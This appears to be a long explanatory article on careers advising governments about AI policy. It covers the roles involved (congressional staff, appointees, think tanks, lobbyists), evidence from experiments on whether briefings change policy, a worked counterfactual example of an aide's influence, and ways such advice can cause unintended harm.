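# Careers advising governments on AI policy: influence and unintended harm

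## The jobs from which people advise governments on AI

Advisers on AI policy inform or draft government decisions about AI without having the final say. Some work inside government, as legislative staff, officials or appointees. Others work for think tanks, contractors or AI companies. Elected politicians cover dozens of subjects and seldom know AI well, so they rely on people they trust to explain it, who can be quite junior.

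The work often begins with very little instruction. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says congressional staff come to him with only "my boss wants to do something on AI". To turn that into something the boss can sign, the staffer first finds out what already exists, which in June 2026 included a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Then the staffer asks committee colleagues for a briefing, calls a few outside experts and hears from companies that each want a particular answer. The staffer puts some options in a memo, perhaps with draft bill text attached, and the politician picks one. But the staffer has already chosen which options to list and whose figures to believe, and most of the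 power in these jobs lies in such choices.

### Congress

Each member of Congress hires a personal staff. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports an average of 15 people per House member, about eight in Washington and the others in the home district. They answer constituents, manage the member's schedule, deal with the press and divide the policy areas among themselves. Veronica Irwin (2026), in the online publication *Transformer*, could find no House member's aide who worked only on AI. In October 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first. A legislative assistant, the aide who usually covers a policy area, can draft bills, letters and hearing questions, all of which go out under the member's name.

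House aides rarely stay long in one job. Between 2006 and 2016, the median time was 1.2 years for a legislative assistant, 1.7 for a legislative director and 2.8 for a chief of staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A promotion counts as leaving a job, so careers on Capitol Hill last longer than these figures suggest. Even so, an aide who learns AI policy from scratch may well have moved on before a major bill passes.

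Committee staff work for the chair, or for the senior member of the minority party, and specialise in whatever the committee covers. They write more of the legislation than personal staff do, run the investigations and prepare the briefings that personal staff adapt for their own members. They can investigate in far more depth than any personal office could. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes a 16-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in which a House subcommittee collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. The majority party fills most committee jobs, so they depend on elections, and Democrats will choose most of the House's few AI specialists when they take control in January 2027.

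Fellows work in the same offices as regular staff and do much the same drafting, but for a fixed term, which in Congress is usually a year. An outside organisation often pays their salary, while the office they join directs their work. TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship both place people this way.

### The executive branch

Political appointees, chosen by the governing party, hold the posts closest to decisions. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people deciding where to work, puts their number at roughly 4,000 across the executive branch. About 225 of them work in the White House offices, which have some 2,000 staff in all. An appointee there can draft an executive order, steer an agency's priorities or broker a compromise between departments, and the president or a department head signs the result. Appointees leave by the end of the administration, and often sooner.

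Career civil servants keep their jobs whichever party wins an election, and they write the detailed rules that implement laws and orders. Staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, specify which items fall under export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign buyers) and where those items may go. Others in the department set technical standards or test AI models. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas, but it steers newcomers away from junior civil service posts because promotion is slow. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that encourages people to pursue careers of this kind, so it may overestimate how much difference one person makes.

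The federal government also takes on part-time advisers known as special government employees, who may keep outside business interests under looser ethics rules.

### States, contractors, think tanks and companies

State legislatures and governors' offices have fewer staff and less technical knowledge than Washington, so one capable hire matters more. Texas lawmakers do most of their legislating in five months every two years, and some legislative jobs last only for the session. A bill that a state adviser drafts can become law far sooner than a federal one, but Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

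Federal agencies also pay outside organisations for technical and policy studies. RAND is the best-known supplier, and others include federally funded research and development centres. Their researchers have no authority to make decisions. Many move in and out of government over their careers, and it is common for them to work for a contractor while the other party holds power.

Independent think tanks have more freedom to choose their own questions, within what their donors will fund. Their researchers publish papers, brief officials they know, and sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration as appointees. Their work has erratic results. *The US AI policy landscape* quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, who thought most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if they were judged by whether the policies they proposed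 were implemented.

Serving on a standing expert panel is less demanding. Members keep their ordinary jobs, meet from time to time and make recommendations that officials are free to ignore. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology was looking for candidates for one such panel, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A seat can still bring access to officials. The White House's AI council includes the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) raises this as a concern.

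Company policy staff and hired lobbyists do the same explaining and drafting on behalf of a firm, for as long as the firm wants them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's lobbyists met with members of both chambers of Congress and with White House and Commerce Department officials, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Company staff and lobbyists often understand the technology better than anyone else in the meeting. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but earns its revenue from the sales that chip rules would restrict.

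### Britain and the European Union

Britain has most of the same jobs in different proportions. In a parliamentary system, civil servants who work for ministers develop more of the policy, so less depends on legislators' own aides. Special advisers, the nearest British counterpart to political appointees, leave when their minister does. In late 2025 Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology takes people from industry on year-long secondments. Think tanks also lend staff. GovAI, a London think tank that works on AI policy, has seconded staff to the department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

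In Brussels, outside experts have helped write the EU's guidance to companies. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in drawing up the EU's Code of Practice, which details how companies whose general-purpose systems pose systemic risk can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. This gave him a formal role in producing the kind of text that a think tank researcher in Washington could expect to comment on from outside. Some of his colleagues gave opinions on the act's scope through the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

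### Why legislatures depend on outsiders

Congress used to have its own technical advisers. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money on it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, studies could start only at the request of a committee chair, the office's governing board, or its director in consultation with the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 for most of the office's last decade, and they relied heavily on contractors. They analysed the likely effects of a technology and of different ways to handle it, but made no recommendations. By the time Congress cut off funding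 in 1995, the office had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

The office was cheap. Its budget peaked in 1995 at $21.3 million, or some $45 million in today's money. Opinions differ on whether it was good value. Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) calls it a resounding success. The Congressional Research Service's history reports that many readers found its work balanced and authoritative, but that critics in Congress thought some reports showed bias, that the office duplicated the work of other agencies, and that its studies came too slowly for the legislative calendar. Slowness would matter more for AI than for most subjects, but it may not be inherent in such an office. Germany kept its equivalent and published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

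The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over part of the Office of Technology Assessment's work. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing". The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget included none of it.

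The same Republican majority that closed the OTA cut House committee staff from 1,947 to 1,258 in one year. In Petersen's series, which is approximate because it relies mostly on old telephone directories, committee staff peaked at 2,233 in 1992 and had fallen to 1,170 by 2023, or 52 per cent of the peak. Members' personal staff, who cover every subject, barely shrank over the same period, so the staff the House lost were mostly specialists.

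Meanwhile, demand for advice has grown. By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year. Lawmakers need someone to explain the technology, and companies can afford to do it. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Meta spent $26 million on lobbying that year, more than the OTA's largest annual budget, not adjusted for inflation. According to Issue One, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly what the OTA would cost for a full year in today's money. Six of those companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress.

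The specialist AI firms still spend less on lobbying than the older giants, but their spending is rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) cautions against comparing these figures too closely because Nvidia used a different accounting method. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Company totals also include lobbying on other issues, such as child safety and electricity prices.

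Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, says that lobbyists now commonly write bills or heavily shape them. She gives no count, and one would be hard to make. It is plausible that aides accept lobbyists' drafts, because an aide with a deadline and six other subjects to cover will be grateful for clean text, whoever wrote it.

### How people get in

Most people enter these jobs with a policy or law degree, a job that shows they know the technology, or experience in a political office or on a campaign. Getting hired then depends a lot on whom they know. 80,000 Hours says it is not unusual for someone entering a new area of Washington policy work to have 20 to 30 informal conversations. Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Party history also matters, and even a past donation to one party can rule someone out of jobs with the other.

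Fellowships can avoid some of these obstacles. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after six years on a House Democrat's staff, where technology questions increasingly swamped him. He modelled it on a scheme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, and a class of 16 started in January 2026, spread across both parties. Fellows do not always get the placement they want. Victoria Houed wanted to work on consumer protection but joined the office of the Speaker of the House. She spent part of 2020 on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas, and also helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander went to the Senate Small Business Committee and worked on renewing a multibillion-dollar programme for commercialising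 science. Moore says that two-thirds of his fellows go on to public service or nonprofits, including Houed, who moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy.

Other programmes train people who already have the jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation runs one for mid-career conservative staff, and GovAI runs a part-time course for staff in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, which three cohorts have completed. GovAI also trains people who want such jobs, through three-month fellowships. These drew 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly double the year before, for 81 places (the director's foreword gives 74), and about 60 per cent of alumni are in longer-term AI governance work a year after finishing. GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, and its donors included Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. When GovAI (2026)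 announced a permanent Washington office in November, it said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

Kosar broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, especially when they lead technical people to stay in government. He also finds them a little embarrassing for Congress, which has the power and the money to hire the same people itself but mostly chooses not to.

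### Advice about present systems and future ones

Two advisers with the same job title may work on quite different questions. Some questions concern systems that people already use, such as whether a chatbot should have to verify its users' ages, or how AI is affecting office work. There is evidence to collect on these questions. For example, GovAI researchers took part in a randomised trial of AI tools on legal tasks and found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks. An official can examine the trial's methods and decide how far to trust it.

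Other questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, so advisers have to reason from assumptions. In a December 2025 study of bioterrorism for GovAI, Luca Righetti considered what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A minister would have no past record to check that number against. Six subject specialists and five practised forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty.

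The line between the two kinds of question moves, sometimes faster than experts expect. In another GovAI project, specialists predicted when language models would reach certain biological capabilities. They put some of these after 2030, but models turned out to have reached them already.

Advice about the present can also become outdated. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which kept rising through 2022. AI rules that fit this year's products could similarly miss next year's danger. Rules written for future systems carry the opposite risk, because the system the adviser expected may never arrive, or may arrive in a form the rule does not cover.

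### Influence, harm and the counterfactual

Lobbying budgets and fellowship placements measure effort, and none of the figures above measures influence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared lobbying sum does not show that any public decision changed.

An adviser's influence is the difference between what a government decides and what it would have decided without the advice or with someone else in the job. Suppose a reporting rule for AI companies had a 30 per cent chance of passing without a certain staffer's work and a 35 per cent chance with it. Her influence is five percentage points, whether or not the rule passes. If it does pass, people will probably give her full credit, and she too may overestimate her influence.

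The two versions of the counterfactual can give very different answers. The AI fellow in Representative Moran's office may matter a good deal if the post would otherwise have been empty, because another staff member would then have covered AI as one topic among several, but may matter hardly at all if the runner-up would have taken the post. GovAI's 18,000 applications for 81 places suggest that good runners-up are easy to find for some of these roles, though the number of applications is weak evidence of how many applicants could do the work. The right comparison depends on what the office would have done without the fellow, which outsiders seldom know.

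Harm is measured against the same baseline as influence, but it concerns outcomes rather than decisions. Advice does harm when it leaves the world worse than it would otherwise have been, whatever the adviser intended. A bad law therefore doesn't prove that the advice was harmful. An aide who persuades a committee to drop the worst clause of a bad bill has done some good, even though the bill that passes is still bad. Advice that leads to a respectable law can also do harm if a better law would otherwise have passed. Since nobody can observe the alternative, people in these jobs may finish their careers without finding out whether they did good or harm.

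## How advice is thought to change government decisions

There is no settled theory of how governments make policy, let alone of how advice changes it. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Academies, 2012) lists about a dozen competing models, none generally accepted. People who go into AI policy tend to think about influence more simply. They expect to explain something a politician doesn't understand, or to write text that someone else adopts. Some hope to have a proposal ready when a crisis creates demand for one, or to gradually change how officials think about a problem. Others help carry out a decision someone else has made. One adviser may do all of these in a year, but each depends on different conditions.

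### Explaining and drafting

An adviser can change a politician's decision by telling her something she doesn't know. For example, a legislator who hasn't had time to read a bill may vote differently after someone she trusts tells her what it would do. This works only if she lacks the information, believes the adviser and is free to act on what she learns. If her party's leaders have already settled her vote, a good briefing will inform her but won't change how she votes.

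Members of Congress often lack information about the bills they vote on. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tried reading bills himself and couldn't make sense of perhaps three-quarters of them. In Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast episode, he describes studying members who joined a committee partway through a session, when little else in Congress was changing, and so began to learn its subject. Colleagues who had been cosponsoring a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. That is a small change among hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73 per cent of the time, which left limited room for an increase. They were also taking advice from someone they already liked, whereas most outside experts have to earn that goodwill.

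Drafting goes further, because the adviser writes the decision in a form the politician can sign. Anyone who wants different wording then has to notice the clause, object to it and write a better one. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share and adapt each other's bill language. A clause that one capable aide writes could therefore end up in several states' bills. At the federal level, people point to RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI.

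### Having a proposal ready

In a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a proposal can sit unused for years and then become law within months. He described three largely independent streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period in which the three coincide. It may open when a disaster makes a problem urgent or an election brings in people who want to act.

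Policy windows close quickly and good proposals take a long time to write, so officials choose from proposals that already exist. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal alive and attach it to a suitable problem when a window opens. On his account, an adviser might have no visible influence for five years and a great deal in the sixth. This is plausible, but advisers whose papers go unread can also use the theory to excuse their lack of influence by claiming that they are waiting for a window.

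An open policy window doesn't lead to change without a workable proposal. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 AI strategy documents that the US government had collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents covered ethics extensively but seldom turned it into specific policies. Schiff suggests that the available solutions may have been technically unworkable or unacceptable to decision-makers, and that agencies also had limited powers.

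Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that there would be a brief window for American AI policy straight after the 2026 midterms, which would end in political chaos once the next primaries began. If he is right, a bill drafted before the election has a much better chance than one an adviser starts writing the following spring.

### Changing how officials see a problem

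By the 1970s, researchers who studied the use of research had found that governments were producing and paying for more and more policy research, but very little of it seemed to affect any decision. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy’s sake* quotes the view of Carol Weiss, a scholar of public policy, that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss thought her colleagues were looking for the wrong kind of effect, because they had expected an official to read a report and do what it recommended.

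Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research, and the process "knowledge creep". An idea appears in a report, then in briefings, news stories and conversations, until officials take it for granted and may not remember where they first came across it. The idea then affects which options they consider when they make a decision. For instance, an official who has come to see AI as a security problem will probably ask different people for options than one who sees it as a consumer protection problem, and so will get different options.

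Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, reports Weiss's estimate that decision makers may take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to accumulating, consistent evidence. This delay is a serious drawback in AI policy because AI systems change several times a year. Weiss also thought ideas entered most easily when they disturbed few institutional interests, and a proposal to restrict some of the world's richest companies would disturb many. She admitted that knowledge creep was mostly a descriptive metaphor and that nobody knew much about how it worked.

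Falk Daviter thinks ideas sometimes enter policy much faster. When agencies compete for control of an issue, each looks for expertise that makes the issue seem like its responsibility, and an agency that wins may rebuild policy around a new view of the problem. AI could well be such an issue, since commerce, defence and energy departments all have a claim to it. But officials would then choose the expertise that suits their department, and the adviser might have little say in how they use it.

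### Carrying out the decision

80,000 Hours argues that implementation is the bottleneck because an idea only matters if a member of Congress works it into a bill or a regulator turns it into an enforceable rule. Someone then has to get the details right, deal with other agencies that object, and draft language that holds up. Its guide adds that decision makers often defer to experts, including agency employees and congressional staff, so people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference.

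Both parts of this argument are plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no figures for either. The word "implementation" also covers two shortages here. One is of people in government who will take up a good idea, which more staff in Congress or the White House would remedy. The other is of people who can make an adopted policy work, which capable agency officials would remedy. Someone choosing between these two kinds of job would want to know which shortage is worse.

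### What the experiments measured

Most of this theory rests on interviews and case histories, which cannot show what would have happened without the advice. Randomised experiments can show this, because researchers give advice to some officials, chosen by lot, and compare them with the rest. Existing experiments differ a lot in how close they come to an actual government decision.

The study about AI measured effects furthest from an actual decision. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the message. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control versions only described the organisation. Half the versions stressed economic and technological competition,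 and the other half stressed ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions one of the stories, about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition.

The experiment measured engagement, meaning that someone in the office clicked a link or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Stories did at least as well as facts, even on a technical subject, and the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. These are relative increases, so if 3 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about one more would have responded to a story. Engagement also doesn't show that a law would change, and nobody in the experiment had to take a position.

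Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, which fits the idea that advice works by supplying what an office lacks. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also responded more, presumably because they had staff to read the email. Legislatures with the least expertise of their own were therefore harder to reach.

Adam Zelizer, now at the University of Chicago, studied whether advice changes legislators' public positions. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern state. He briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, drawn at random from a list of 16. Each legislator got a one-page report on each bill and a discussion of about 15 minutes. He told Grossmann that it took about 20 briefings to win one extra cosponsor. When he repeated the work in 2016, the briefings also affected legislators who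 shared an office with someone he had briefed, by about 60 per cent as much as those he briefed directly.

Who does the briefing seems to matter. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a legislative staffer and a citizen advocate present the same information on veterans' bills to different legislators, assigned at random. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills without any briefing, 26.7 per cent after a briefing from the staffer and 13.5 per cent after one from the advocate. Part of the staffer's lead was luck, because random assignment had given him more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the lead to about four percentage points. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well and got into nearly all the meetings he sought, so a lack of access does not explain his result.

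In three further experiments, college lobbyists in a Northern state sent information to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. The information made no difference, but hardly anyone tweeted in any group, so these experiments are weak evidence that lobbying fails. The comparison between the staffer and the advocate supports the view that advice counts for more when it comes from inside. But it involved only one staffer and one advocate, each with fewer than 30 legislators to brief, and the staffer may just have been better at briefing.

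Cosponsoring a bill does not make it law, either. One of Zelizer's bills would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a state scholarship. Few politicians, if any, would oppose this, but it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars and it didn't pass.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether showing research to mayors changed the policies their towns used. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a 2016 convention for new administrations to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters. In the control group, 32 per cent of towns were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the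 invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised it by about four points.

A ten-point increase is large for a 45-minute session, and it is the best evidence that ignorance can hold a policy back. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, the researchers found that most wanted to know the results of studies on early childhood programmes and changed their beliefs when they heard them, although about a quarter did not. But reminder letters are easy to adopt, because a Brazilian mayor can order them without asking anyone, they are cheap, and no industry spends money opposing them. A trusted association of municipalities had also organised the session. Hjort and his colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, without any research, might have worked just as well.

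In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) studied what happens to advice after a government has agreed to try it. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. Most tested the wording of letters or emails, such as those asking people to pay overdue fines. City staff helped design the trials, cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance and received the results in a short report. From 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had since used any of the tested versions.

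Only 27 per cent of the trials had led to adoption, meaning continued use, whether or not residents benefited. The strength of the results made little difference. Cities adopted 25 per cent of the ideas that had no effect or a negative one, and 30 per cent of those with a clear positive effect. A group of 118 researchers and practitioners had guessed 11 and 47 per cent respectively, according to a policy brief on the same trials by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

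The city was more likely to keep using a letter from a trial if it had already been sending one of that kind. It kept the new version in 14 of 21 such cases, but in only 6 of 52 where the trial had introduced a new letter. The researchers attribute this to inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month only has to change the words, whereas a new letter needs a person, a budget and a place in the routine. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the difference, because 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the results had them right. When the researchers asked city employees what would help, the employees ranked stronger evidence near the bottom and priority from the leadership near the top.

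This supports what 80,000 Hours says about implementation, since the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had if they had adopted every effective idea. It is less encouraging for people who hope to influence policy by doing better research. If AI policy works at all like city letters, an adviser is more likely to have lasting success by adding a question to a form that companies already submit than by designing a new reporting system.

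### Reasons to doubt that advice matters much

In most of these experiments, researchers chose at random which officials would get the advice. Politicians normally choose their own advisers, and they mostly choose people who agree with them. If a senator who wants light regulation of AI hires an aide who wants the same, and follows every memo the aide writes, the aide will look very influential. But the senator might have cast the same votes without an aide. Weiss herself recognised that officials often use research to support a position they already hold, which she and a co-author called a "fig leaf of rationality".

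This kind of selection works better for broad outlook than for detail. A senator who wants some regulation of frontier AI probably has no opinion on how much computation must go into training a model before the rules apply to it, and an aide may well choose the threshold. Such details can determine whether a law covers three companies or thirty. Advisers can therefore still influence details despite the objection, but it does cast doubt on claims of influence where a politician only did what he had always said he would do.

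Leicht raises a different objection, that demand for neutral expertise has shrunk. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argues that safety advocates succeeded in 2023 because they reached politicians first. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were happy to admit it, and experts gave them a clear explanation that included warnings about the risks. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly and later founded a government institute for AI safety and hosted an international summit.

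By 2025, Leicht says, politicians knew more about AI than before, though less than they thought. Many Republicans associated safety with the Biden administration. Experts had reputations too, and an aide could find out in one search which side someone had taken on a disputed bill such as California's SB 1047. An expert who asks for a meeting is now treated like any other advocate, and needs allies and some way to affect what politicians care about. Leicht thinks polls do not help much, because voters who say they favour AI safety rules rank other issues far above them. Proposals that carry little political risk and attract little attention can still pass with support from both parties, but he thinks most safety proposals are too politically risky for that.

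*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) offers some independent support for this. It surveyed 129 state legislators and studied four laws on AI from 2019 to 2022. Legislators of both parties were at first willing to defer to nonpartisan experts, especially academics, but became less willing as AI became part of older party disputes and lobbying became better organised. The evidence has gaps. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and the study chose laws that had passed, so it could not show where deference to experts had failed. The emails to state legislators also date from 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and legislators might well be less receptive to them now.

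Leicht is probably right about first impressions, but he may be wrong about expertise in general. A year after he wrote, congressional staff were still going to Samuel Hammond wanting to do something on AI but without a specific proposal. A politician can have firm views on AI and still not know what a bill should contain. This suggests that advisers' explanations of AI are less useful to politicians than they were in 2023, and that the usefulness of drafting has declined less.

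### A worked example

A committee aide who wants a bill to require AI companies to report serious incidents to a federal agency needs three things to happen. The committee chair must seriously consider her proposal, the chair must then add a clause that would otherwise have been missing, and the clause must survive amendments, negotiation and votes until the bill becomes law. The chance of all three is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and then by the chance of the third given the first two.

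The aide might have an 80 per cent chance of being heard, a 25 per cent chance of changing the text if she is, and a 10 per cent chance that the new text survives. Her overall chance of success would then be 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but there is a rough guide to the first two. The staffer whom Camp and colleagues worked with met 86 per cent of his legislators but moved their support by only about four points, so 25 per cent may be generous, even for someone who works for the chair.

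Her influence is less than 2 per cent if someone else would have done part of the same work. The table considers two alternatives to hiring her. The runner-up for her job would have wanted the same clause but been slightly less persuasive. If the post had been left empty, a think tank would have suggested the clause.

| | The aide | The runner-up | Empty post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being heard | 80% | 70% | 30% |
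| Chance of changing the text, if heard | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the text survives | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the clause becomes law | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Difference the aide makes | | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

The aide raises the clause's chance of becoming law by 0.6 percentage points compared with the runner-up for her job. Most of the 2 per cent chance comes from the job itself, which would have given anyone competent access to the chair. If she tried ten such clauses over her career, she would add 0.06 laws on average. That may still be worth a career if the law is important enough, since a rule on frontier AI could affect a great many people. But if she is wrong about the clause, she raises the chance of a bad law by the same 0.6 points.

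The answer depends on what the runner-up wants. If he had no interest in incident reporting and nobody else would have proposed it, the aide's influence on the clause would be the full two points. An applicant with unusual priorities may therefore have more influence than one with unusual talent. But if the runner-up would have done something just as useful in the job, the world has gained nothing from the aide getting it instead.

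Errors in these estimates also multiply, so someone who overestimates each of the three chances by 50% will overestimate the result by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). People are especially likely to overestimate the second of these chances, because a chair who listens willingly to a proposal may already have been leaning towards it.

Hardly anyone has measured what happens when one adviser replaces another. The closest evidence comes from trials in American cities, where DellaVigna and colleagues checked whether the employee who had worked on each trial was still there. Cities adopted the tested idea in 33 per cent of cases if that person had stayed and 19 per cent if not. The difference could be due to chance, and departments that keep their staff may also be better run in other ways. If it does reflect the person, much of what an adviser achieves can be lost when she changes jobs.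 Legislative assistants in the House have typically changed jobs after little more than a year.

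## Why advice could make outcomes worse

80,000 Hours warns that government jobs in AI policy carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. It says an adviser might, for example, tie AI safety so closely to one political camp that the other finds it easy to dismiss, give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or help suppress a technology that would have done a great deal of good.

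This ranking is a judgement unsupported by figures. 80,000 Hours reasons that even small federal policies can have large effects, that most people in government have priorities other than AI safety, and that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report is to correct. 80,000 Hours wants people to take these jobs, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their dangers, which makes its warning more credible.

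Critics of the field also worry that advice about future AI can draw attention away from present harms, help companies shape the rules in their own favour, or speed up an international AI race.

### Learning before proposing

Warnings about this harm predate most jobs advising governments on AI. In 2017 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours that people working on long-term AI policy could accidentally do more harm than good. They might make an arms race more likely by telling governments that AI offers an advantage over rivals without saying enough about cooperation, or discredit the field with poor or sensationalist analysis. Brundage thought research was more valuable than advocacy at the time, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

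In October 2018, 80,000 Hours published a more general warning, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. It argued that the more important a problem is, the worse it is to set back work on it, and that when few people work on a problem, each of them has a large effect on its reputation and on who joins later. In the article's current version, 80,000 Hours says AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. It considers global health much safer. It generally advises people to work in an area for at least one to three years before leading anything high-stakes. Newcomers to AI policy were commonly told to spend those years learning how government works and leave specific proposals for later.

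Part of this advice is now out of date. Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, and he expected that putting policy into practice would not become critical for years. Lawmakers are already passing AI bills, so an adviser who waits three years to propose anything may miss several policy windows. The field is also now too large for a newcomer to do much to set its reputation. But advisers are no less likely to be wrong than before, and their mistakes are now more likely to end up in law.

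### Mistaken rules and false comfort

Advice does lasting harm only if it is wrong, the government adopts it as a rule, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. The probabilities of these three steps multiply, as they do for the steps to success, so most bad advice does no damage because nobody acts on it.

Mistakes are harder to correct in statutes than in executive orders or agency guidance. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Repealing a statute takes a new majority, and by then companies will have built compliance teams around the law and officials will have careers in administering it. A compute threshold (a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a stated number of calculations) might therefore stay in a statute long after developers have found ways to build dangerous models with less computation.

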